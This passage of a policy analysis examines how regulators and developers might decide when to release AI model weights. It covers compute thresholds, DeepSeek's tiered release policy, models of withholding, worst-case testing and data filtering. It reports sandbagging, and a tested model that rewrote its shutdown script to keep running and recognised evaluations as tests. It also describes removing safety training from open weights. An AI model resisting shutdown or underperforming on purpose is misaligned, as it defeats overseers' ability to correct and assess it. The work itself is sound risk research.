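A trained model can also do better if it runs for longer on a problem. The user can let it write out a long chain of reasoning, or have it try many times and keep the best answer. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP to write 100,000 tokens. This is a tiny fraction of its training compute, and no current threshold counts it. A host can limit how long its model runs on each request, but people who download the weights can use as much compute as they have.

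Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning, better prompting and similar improvements after the main training run can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to 20. A model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. They suggest that regulators allow a roughly tenfold margin for future methods, but they doubt that these gains would let a model skip several generations. They wrote in 2024, before companies had released models trained at length to reason, so the estimate may now be too low.

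Compute thresholds can also miss models trained on a stronger model's outputs. The Commission tells developers to count the operations used to generate private synthetic data, including any examples they discard, but not those used to train the model that generated it. Suppose a hosted model took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses a trillion parameters per token. Generating 100 billion tokens of examples takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and training a 14-billion-parameter model on them takes another 8.4 × 10^21. If the small model's original training took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is about 1.5 × 10^24, far below the EU's threshold. If the examples are already public, the developer can also leave out the compute used to generate them.

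Distillation doesn't always work this well. Xiao and colleagues found that models made by distilling or pruning larger ones usually had lower density than the originals. But in Burden and colleagues' trial, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than GPT-4o. Aguirre's proposal to count the larger model's training would close this gap in principle, although a regulator might struggle to prove where a developer got its data.

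A developer could also divide its training among several models that each stay below the threshold. The Commission partly addresses this by adding up the compute of models whose weights a developer merges.

### Counting parameters or setting a test score

Parameters are even easier to count than operations, and anyone with the weights can check the number. But parameter count is a worse guide to ability because it leaves out the amount of training. In two of the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took only 7.5 × 10^22. A limit on size would also encourage developers to train small models for longer, which would make the open models easier to run, including for people who want to misuse them.

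Test scores measure what a regulator cares about more directly than compute or size, but they come later and are easier to manipulate. If the test questions, or close copies, were in the training data, a model can score well by remembering the answers. This helps companies that advertise high scores, but under a rule that bars open release above a certain score, it could block a fairly weak model. A score that is too low is more dangerous, because users might recover the hidden ability once the weights are public. A developer could train its model to fail the relevant questions, or a deceptive model might underperform on its own, which researchers call sandbagging.

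Small changes in a prompt's wording can also shift a score considerably. A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since someone may later find a better way to prompt it.

Some researchers combine the two approaches in "effective compute", which adjusts a training total for improvements in algorithms. In principle, this would fix much of the decay of fixed thresholds. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because there is no agreed test to base it on and outsiders would need confidential details to check the result.

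### Compute as a trigger for tests

Heim and Koessler would use a training-compute threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely. Compute predicts how well a model predicts text, which in turn predicts its capabilities, which partly predict its risk. Errors build up at each step, so if each of the three correlations in a simple linear chain were 0.8, the correlation between compute and risk would be only 0.8³, or about 0.51. That is strong enough to help decide which developers to question, but too weak to justify banning a release.

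They therefore want crude measures to trigger light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and the test results to determine any heavier ones. American environmental regulators similarly check a contaminant's concentration before ordering a full risk assessment. Precautions can also start at the compute threshold, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

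The natural precaution in a tiered release rule is for developers to keep the weights of any model that crosses the threshold private until evaluators have finished testing it. They could then publish the weights if the results were good enough. The delay may prove unnecessary, but nobody can undo a mistaken release. Because crossing the threshold would only trigger a test, a regulator could set it fairly low. Even a low threshold would miss small biological models, which would need their own trigger.

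## Thresholds that move with the strongest available models

A rule can compare each new model with the ones people can already use, instead of setting a fixed threshold. If anyone can already download a model that is just as good at planning a cyberattack, publishing another may add little risk. The rule doesn't go out of date as models improve, because the comparison moves with them. Its main weakness is that, for the same reason, it can eventually permit models that would once have seemed far too dangerous.

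### DeepSeek's three levels

The clearest example comes from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou AI company that publishes its models' weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence. On 3 December 2026 it posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the policy as China's first to deal specifically with open-weight release of frontier models. By the next day DeepSeek had taken the document off its website, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), so the details may still change.

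The policy covers four domains:

- cyberattacks, mainly large-scale ones;
- chemical and biological risks, where a model makes it easier to design, obtain or release a weapon;
- harmful manipulation of large groups or of people who make important decisions;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

In each domain, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the business outlet Yicai, that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is less reassuring for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model could train that inclination into it.

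DeepSeek then compares the candidate with the strongest downloadable models and with the leading models that companies offer only as a hosted service. DeepSeek assigns the candidate a separate level in each domain instead of an overall ranking, because a model that trails the leaders on average might still lead in one dangerous area.

Suppose s is a candidate's score in one domain, O is the best open model's score and F is the score that marks the hosted frontier. The levels are then roughly:

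| Level | Comparison | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | s < O | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | O ≤ s < F | Red-line analysis, safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | s ≥ F | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

The inequalities are a simplification. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. At every level, DeepSeek tests the weights without the filters that protect its hosted service.

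A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek will not accept, whatever other models can do. The policy takes its five red lines across the four domains from a framework by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each red line depends on where the model runs, who might cause the harm, and which abilities would make it possible.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an account from the technology site Zhidongxi, reports that at L2, DeepSeek must prioritize safeguards that keep working after release. At L3, the weights stay private unless the analysis shows that the remaining risk is safely below the red line. DeepSeek records this margin internally but doesn't promise to publish the analysis, so outsiders may be unable to check it.

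DeepSeek approves hosting a model and publishing its weights as separate decisions, so it could offer an L3 model through its website and keep the weights private. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek requires its safety evaluation teams to be independent of the teams that manage releases. Each model's documentation must summarise the test results and the reasons for releasing it.

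These precautions are useful, but the company still judges its own models. Such self-assessment falls far short of the independent certification that Toh and Jain want, and Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### How one release changes the next decision

In a hypothetical example of how the levels move, the best open model in some domain starts with a score of 60 and the best hosted model starts with 80.

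| Situation | Best open model | Hosted frontier | New candidate | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 80 | 65 | L2 |
| After the developer publishes the 65 | 65 | 80 | 64 | L1 |
| After another developer publishes a 79 | 79 | 80 | 78 | L1 |
| After a hosted model reaches 95 | 79 | 95 | 82 | L2 |

The model that scores 64 would have been L2 at the start, but it becomes L1 once people can download the model that scores 65. After the model that scores 79 comes out, nearly every candidate is L1, and only those scoring from 79 up to 80 are L2.

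The last row shows a different kind of drift. The model that scores 82 would have been L3 when the strongest hosted model scored 80, but it becomes L2 because a company has offered a stronger model behind filters and account checks. That is a weak reason to relax the rule, since criminals may not be able to get the same help from the hosted model as from downloaded weights.

An L1 release can't raise the open reference in its domain, because by definition it scores below the best open model. If every developer followed DeepSeek's policy, the reference would rise only after a red-line analysis and a committee's approval. But a developer with no such policy can raise the reference at any time.

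Testing errors can also move the threshold, because evaluators who underestimate a candidate model may rate it L1 even though it is stronger than every open model.

### When the drift is reasonable

The drift makes sense when the new model is a substitute for the old one. If people can already download the model that scored 79, and it is cheap to run and easy to modify, then withholding one that scored 78 would deny them a useful alternative and do little to stop an attacker. This is the reasoning behind marginal risk.

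But two models with equal scores may not be equally easy to use. Commey (2026) gives the example of Kimi K3 in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of release decisions. Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026 but recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Suppose another developer makes a model that scores slightly lower on cyberattacks but runs on a single desktop computer. It would be L1 under DeepSeek's policy, but it could make cyberattack capabilities available to many more people.

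Small steps can also add up. Four releases that each raise the best open score by five points would take it from 60 to 80. Each might look harmless compared with the one before, even if a single 20-point jump would have been unacceptable. DeepSeek's risk estimates are supposed to record a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one, which should help. It would help more if DeepSeek compared each candidate with the best open model from a fixed date.

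The red lines protect better because they do not depend on other models, but DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. Suppose a red line corresponds to a score of 75. While the best open model scores 60, a model that scores 78 is L2, and the analysis would probably stop its release. If a careless developer then openly releases a model that scores 79, the model that scores 78 becomes L1 and skips the analysis.

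DeepSeek could still refuse to publish it after the ordinary assessment. But it would be safer to require a red-line analysis at L1 too whenever the reference model is near or past a red line, in keeping with NTIA's caution about unsafe open models.

A regulator could try to keep careless releases from shifting the threshold by counting only models that had passed an approved assessment. The comparison would then no longer reflect what attackers can obtain, and the rule might withhold models that add almost no risk. Both choices have drawbacks, but the red lines make it less important to choose exactly the right reference models.

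When a threshold is tied to the strongest open models, a few companies have a great deal of influence over it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, September 2026) lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open models.

### The gap between open and hosted models

How fast the threshold moves depends partly on how far the best open models trail the best hosted ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, published the most direct recent measurement in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a gap of four to seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

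AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In one that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

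The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI considers them weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so they may be slightly better than the results suggest.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far as the others, but an attacker could afford many more attempts with it. DeepSeek's levels are based on ability and do not directly account for these price differences.

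The gap may not keep shrinking. AISI found some of the largest jumps it had seen in two hosted models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and did not predict whether open models would soon match them. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

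For AI abilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

If the gap stays at about six months, a purely relative rule restricts any particular ability for only about six months. A candidate that matches the hosted frontier in January is L3. By July the best open model has reached the same score, and soon afterwards an equally capable candidate is L1. The harm it could enable may be just as serious as in January, unless defenders have used the time to prepare.

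### Export controls and scheduled releases

The US government once planned to use the strongest open model to set the limits of an export control. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 generally required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the strongest open one.

The exemption for weaker closed models followed the same logic as L1, since guarding a model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. Its threshold would also have moved in the same way. With the invented scores, a closed model scoring 70 could have needed a licence while the best open model scored 60, but not after someone published the model scoring 79. A foreign company could therefore have loosened American export controls by publishing a strong model.

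In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply, as Commey notes. The government's June 2026 order instead named two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so a new open release would not automatically have changed its scope. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the order treated foreigners' use of the hosted models as an export and required a licence for it.

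A proposal from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, would raise the open reference on a schedule. AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats such as model theft. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), by Gupta, Fuller and Speer, would grant this protection only to companies that commit to regular open-weight releases. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

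They argue that many developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies publish weights only occasionally, which makes their releases hard to plan around. Regular releases would also let many hosting companies offer the same model and compete on price.

The independent evaluation is better than relying only on a comparison with existing models. But a release schedule creates pressure to pass a model on time, especially if a company could lose its legal protection by missing a release. The plan would work best if a company could meet its commitment with a weaker model whenever a stronger one failed the evaluation. Hedlin instead suggests that the government promise to pay American developers for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Developers would not be paid for unsafe models, but they would have no release deadline to meet.

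### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

All these approaches assume that delay is worth something. Commey examines this assumption with a mathematical model of three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who act mainly when access is easy; and defenders spread across many organisations. The developer has four options:

- keep the model behind controlled access;
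- give it to selected defenders first and publish it later;
- publish the weights at once with safeguards;
- publish them at once with few restrictions.

Commey ranks the options by their total value to society:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the flow of benefits, such as privacy and competition, and H is the expected harm at time t, including harm from opportunistic misuse. H grows when attackers' abilities exceed defenders'. The discount rate ρ gives later effects less weight. I is a one-time deduction for irreversible losses, and is usually larger for open weights.

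If the developer withholds the model, adversaries and defenders look for substitutes. Either group might use a foreign model or build its own, and adversaries might steal one. Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Whenever the adversaries' rate is higher, withholding the model gives them more time with the ability than it gives defenders.

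Publishing the model adds most to the groups that would otherwise have gone without. By time t, it adds this much expected ability to a group:

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

The factor q is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. If q is 1 for everyone, the results after one year are:

| Group | Chance of already having a substitute | Ability added by release |
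|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers, if they find almost no substitutes | About 0% | About 1 |

In this example, release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. Whether release is a good idea depends on how many opportunistic attackers there are and how much damage they would do. With different rates, release can also help sophisticated adversaries more than defenders. If the adversaries' rate is only 0.2 and the defenders' is 1.5, release adds 0.82 for the adversaries and 0.22 for the defenders.

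Withholding therefore helps most when capable adversaries have few substitutes and easy access would lead to a lot of opportunistic misuse. It does the least good against an adversary that already has an equivalent model. Commey finds that publishing with safeguards is then better than controlled access if:

Δb + Δh_D − Δm > ρΔI

The left side of the inequality is the change in other benefits, plus the harm that better-equipped defenders prevent, minus the added opportunistic misuse. ΔI is the added irreversible loss. If the inequality holds, withholding the model mainly delays defenders. If misuse or irreversible losses are large enough, withholding it can still be right even though doing so does not affect the strongest adversary.

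Giving defenders early access is an obvious compromise, but it works only if they act quickly. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and publication follows after τ years, the chance that a typical defender finishes before both publication and the adversary's substitute is:

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

With Commey's baseline rates of μ = 2.5 and λ_S = 0.95, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ_S = 4), it succeeds only 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would barely improve on that.

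A head start of 1.72 years was the best option in the baseline case, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey then varied 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and release with few restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% of cases in the highest quarter.

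Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument, so these percentages are not the odds that each policy is right. Wider input ranges raised the share for controlled access to 32.3%. The model also assumes that each group searches for substitutes independently, so it can't represent a leak that reaches everyone at once.

An incident in July 2026 shows how safeguards on hosted models can hinder defenders. An AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, whose staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried hosted frontier models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted model of their own in reserve, but did not conclude that hosts should drop their safeguards. An organisation could get such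 a model through a gated download.

Commey's analysis suggests that reviewers making a comparison like DeepSeek's should also estimate how soon each group could get a substitute, how useful the new model would be to that group, and how quickly defenders could turn access into working protection. Reviewers can't answer these questions from AISI's figure of four to seven months, because it measures the time between model releases, not how long a particular hospital or criminal group takes to get a model working. Commey also proposes that reviewers reconsider a decision when a strong foreign model comes out, running costs fall sharply, or promised protections fail to appear.

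## Testing the weights before they are released

Before a model enters the open tier, its developer has to show that it would stay below the tier's limit even if someone removed its filters, gave it tools and trained it further. The developer can't show this by testing the hosted service, because people who download the weights don't have to keep the developer's safeguards.

### What a test of the hosted service measures

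A hosted model usually sits behind filters, so a tester who gets no useful answer may not know whether a filter or the model was responsible. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models with chemical and biological questions, and separately counted the requests that the service silently dropped and those that the model refused. The rate of silent drops was as high as 78.6%.

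A model's refusals are also poor evidence that its weights are safe to release, because people can cheaply remove the safety training from open weights. Jin and colleagues found that the models that best resisted manipulation gave instructions at least as usable as other models' when they did comply.

A decision to release a model's weights should rest on how the model scores after its developer has trained it to be as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long biological-risk questions because it refused to answer them. A version that OpenAI had trained to be as dangerous as possible scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

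### Four steps

A developer or regulator can get from the bare weights to a decision in four steps:

1. Run the weights without the service's filters.
2. Give the model tools and a good agent program.
3. Estimate what a capable outsider could achieve by training it further.
4. Compare the highest credible result with the limit, and leave a margin.

Tools can greatly improve a model's test results. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. But the tools have to suit the task. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser for hacking challenges, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found helpful information in only 4%.

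### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out the third step before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asks whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

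Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to produce worst-case versions for biology and cybersecurity, which they did not release.

| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, a hosted model | One point better on one internal test and worse on the rest; about equal on outside tests | Equal or worse on every test |
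| Open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2, Qwen 3) | Generally the strongest, by a small margin | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols | Not compared |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either domain. Wallace and colleagues found that it might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but did not significantly advance the frontier, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. They had not fine-tuned the rival open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them.

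The cybersecurity result is less reassuring than it looks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early. A better agent program might fix some of these without changing the weights, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the agent programs they used were simple. They also had little training data, and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

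The margin in biology may also have been thin. The worst-case model was close to o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, but by July 2025 OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

### Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) shows how much a provider's filters can change a result. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation and agreed the fee in advance, but had no part in designing the tests or interpreting the results. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's August model with and without guardrails in five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with its April predecessor, two other open models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and the hosted GPT 5.6 Sol.

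In tests of whether the model would let people shut it down, it rewrote the shutdown script to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Testing only the guarded service would have missed 70% of this behaviour.

Concordia AI found that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown tests as tests, so these percentages may not predict what it does in ordinary use. The difference between the two is probably more reliable, since the same problem affects both. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported in October that DeepSeek's latest model could still disable software intended to shut it down.

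Attempts to bypass the safeguards lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

Concordia AI also found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and hosted models in all five areas. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 would presumably place such a model in L1, the level with the lightest checks, because it assigns levels by comparing what models can do. The shutdown result shows why a regulator should also look at what a model tends to do.

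Concordia AI tested the model through a programming interface, without access to its internal workings. The tests therefore don't show how much more an outsider could get from the weights by training them, which OpenAI tried to measure. The report came out about three months after the August version, too late to be a condition of that version's release. Tencent had two outside firms test its Hy4 model before release, according to Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026).

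### Why a pass does not cover derivatives

Even if a published model has passed every test, nobody has to test its derivatives, the versions other people make from it, before people use them. Toh and Jain point out that the models people run differ more from the one evaluators tested with each generation.

Public repositories already hold millions of models, too many for a regulator to test. Many of them derive from a fairly small number of originals, so the regulator could instead ask the developer of an original for evidence about the whole family, for example that nobody could push the model over the limit with $5 million of further training. OpenAI's study supports a claim of this kind about ability. A similar claim about behaviour would be much harder to support, because a new owner could retrain the model.

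Even a good claim about what a model can do covers only the training methods and budgets that evaluators considered at the time. It doesn't cover what people might achieve by combining the model with other models.

### Who is assumed to be trying

The result of a worst-case test depends heavily on which attacker the evaluators assume. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by their technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Two of Zhang's examples need quite different tests.

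| | Radicalised graduate researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| People | One | Five, with an informal leader |
| Knowledge | Graduate training in microbiology | Basic concepts, little about particular targets |
| Equipment | A shared university laboratory | Commercial hacking tools and rented infrastructure |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to a week |
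| What to test | Help with planning a long project, using participants with real expertise | Help with researching targets and filling gaps in knowledge, over several sessions |

A microbiology quiz would reveal little about the danger from the researcher, who already knows the subject, but it might reveal much more about the danger from a group of beginners.

The number of attempts a model needs also matters. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking problems. Such a model could still be useful to an attacker searching published code for flaws, who can keep trying in private, but nearly useless to someone attacking a live network, where repeated attempts would risk discovery.

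The researcher with $1,000 could not pay for training like OpenAI's, but if the weights are open, they could download a modified version that a richer group had made and shared. Evaluators should therefore assume that the most capable group likely to publish a modified version has already done so, and then ask what a weaker attacker could do with that version.

Zhang compared the safety policies of 12 developers and found that few describe attackers in much detail. Magic, an AI company, specifies a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others use phrases such as "low-skilled actor" or don't describe an attacker at all. DeepSeek and other major open-weight developers had published very little on the subject. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's design in advance, so that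 it is harder to switch to a weaker attacker after a bad result.

### Errors in both directions

Evaluators may pass a dangerous model if their tests reveal too little of what it can do. Zhang cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when they could generate more text, which suggests that tests allowing only a little text have underestimated the models' abilities. Putting more effort into testing reduces this error but can't eliminate it.

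The opposite mistake is to block a harmless model because its score looks alarming. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro beat human baselines on some biology tests, but that alone doesn't establish any marginal risk. To measure marginal risk, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who don't. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search. The comparison with internet search strengthened the case for concern, although answering questions is much easier than laboratory work.

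Automated scoring can cause both errors. Jin and colleagues used a language model as a judge and checked it against three human experts. On a 100-point scale, the judge rated models' defences 23.8 points higher than the experts did, which made the models look safer. It also rated the harmfulness of the models' answers 18.4 points higher, which made them look more dangerous. They use the judge only to rank models. A regulator with a fixed limit would need to correct the judge's scores before applying it.

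### How large the margin should be

The margin has to cover measurement error and later improvements in tools and prompting. If L is the limit, s the highest score that evaluators reached and u their allowance for error, the remaining margin is:

M = L − s − u

If better tools and prompting add g points a month to what the same weights can do, the margin lasts M/g months.

DeepSeek's scores on Humanity's Last Exam give a rough estimate of g. SemiAnalysis lists the April preview of V4 Pro at 37.7% without tools and 48.2% with them, a gain of 10.5 points. By August the gain from tools was 17.3 points, an increase of 6.8 points in about four months, or 1.7 points a month. Some of this increase probably came from changes to the weights, so a model whose weights stayed the same might improve more slowly.

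Suppose the limit is 75, the allowance for error is 3 points, and a model scores 60 with tools. Its margin is 12 points, which would last about seven months at that rate. If evaluators had measured the 60 without tools, adding the August gain would raise the score to 77.3, which is over the limit.

Evaluators can also express a margin as a length of time. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the April version of V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. If the limit were set at the level of those models, tools that gave V4 Pro the equivalent of four months' progress would use up half the margin.

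Gains from tools and prompting probably slow as people approach the limit of what a given set of weights can do. But publication is permanent, so a seven-month margin is enough only if the gains level off by then or defenders are ready for what the model could do. A developer should therefore state the margin, the rate of improvement it assumes and the kind of attacker it has in mind. If the margin is too small, the developer can keep the model hosted, or try to remove the hazardous knowledge and repeat all the tests on the new version.

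## Withholding the hazardous part of a general model

A developer whose general model is too dangerous to publish may be able to release a copy that lacks the dangerous knowledge. To do this, the developer has to keep the model from learning that knowledge, or make the knowledge collect in parts of the model that can be deleted before release. Refusals and filters aren't enough, because they leave the knowledge in the weights.

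### Leaving text out of the training data

The simplest method is to remove hazardous text before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, one using all the text and the others using filtered versions.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents passed this stage. A small language model then reads the rest and removes those that are too close to weapons-related biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document that failed the first, about 8% to 9% of the total.

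O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that models could answer without knowing any biology. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. These models showed no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

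The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text had no effect on the filtered models' biothreat knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous topics.

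This is still a modest amount of training. It took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run 10,000 steps can run more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably cost more, which a government could afford but a lone graduate student could not.

A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on a set of 1,000 biology questions. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no defence stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can look up the right passage gains little from a model that repeats it. A much stronger model might help more, by combining dozens of papers and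 explaining why an experiment had failed.

Filtering training data seems to keep a model from learning specific facts, but not from learning tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a tendency from almost anywhere in its training data, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents.

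### Putting hazardous knowledge into removable modules

Filtering removes the knowledge for everyone, so a developer that wants one version for approved virologists and another for the public has to train a separate model for each. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) that produces several versions from a single training run.

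A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a large block of weights called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The layer adds together the outputs of whichever parts are switched on:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the information entering the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. To remove a subject, the developer sets its module's m to 0 in every layer and deletes the module's weights.

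During training, each batch of text carries a label for its subject. The label determines which parts process the text and which parts learn from it. In the main experiment, on a model with 800 million parameters, the rules were:

| Text in the batch | Parts that process it | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, plus one random module in 20% of batches | Every part in use |
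| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the rest of the active model in half of the batches |

The virology module learns from every virology batch, so virology knowledge collects there. Including a random module in some general batches trains the core to work well with or without modules. Letting the core learn from half of the virology batches makes the full model better at virology, but the public copy then also learns something from hazardous text. Developers can adjust this proportion and would probably want it lower for an open release.

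The experiment had four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions. Roland and colleagues compared five of them with separately filtered models, which together took five times as much computing power to train. They also tried LoRA, a method that uses less computing power and trains small add-ons after the main run. LoRA did about as well as GRAM with one add-on at a time, but its add-ons interfered with each other when several were on, while GRAM's modules did not.

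To measure what each version had kept or lost, they used a compute ratio:

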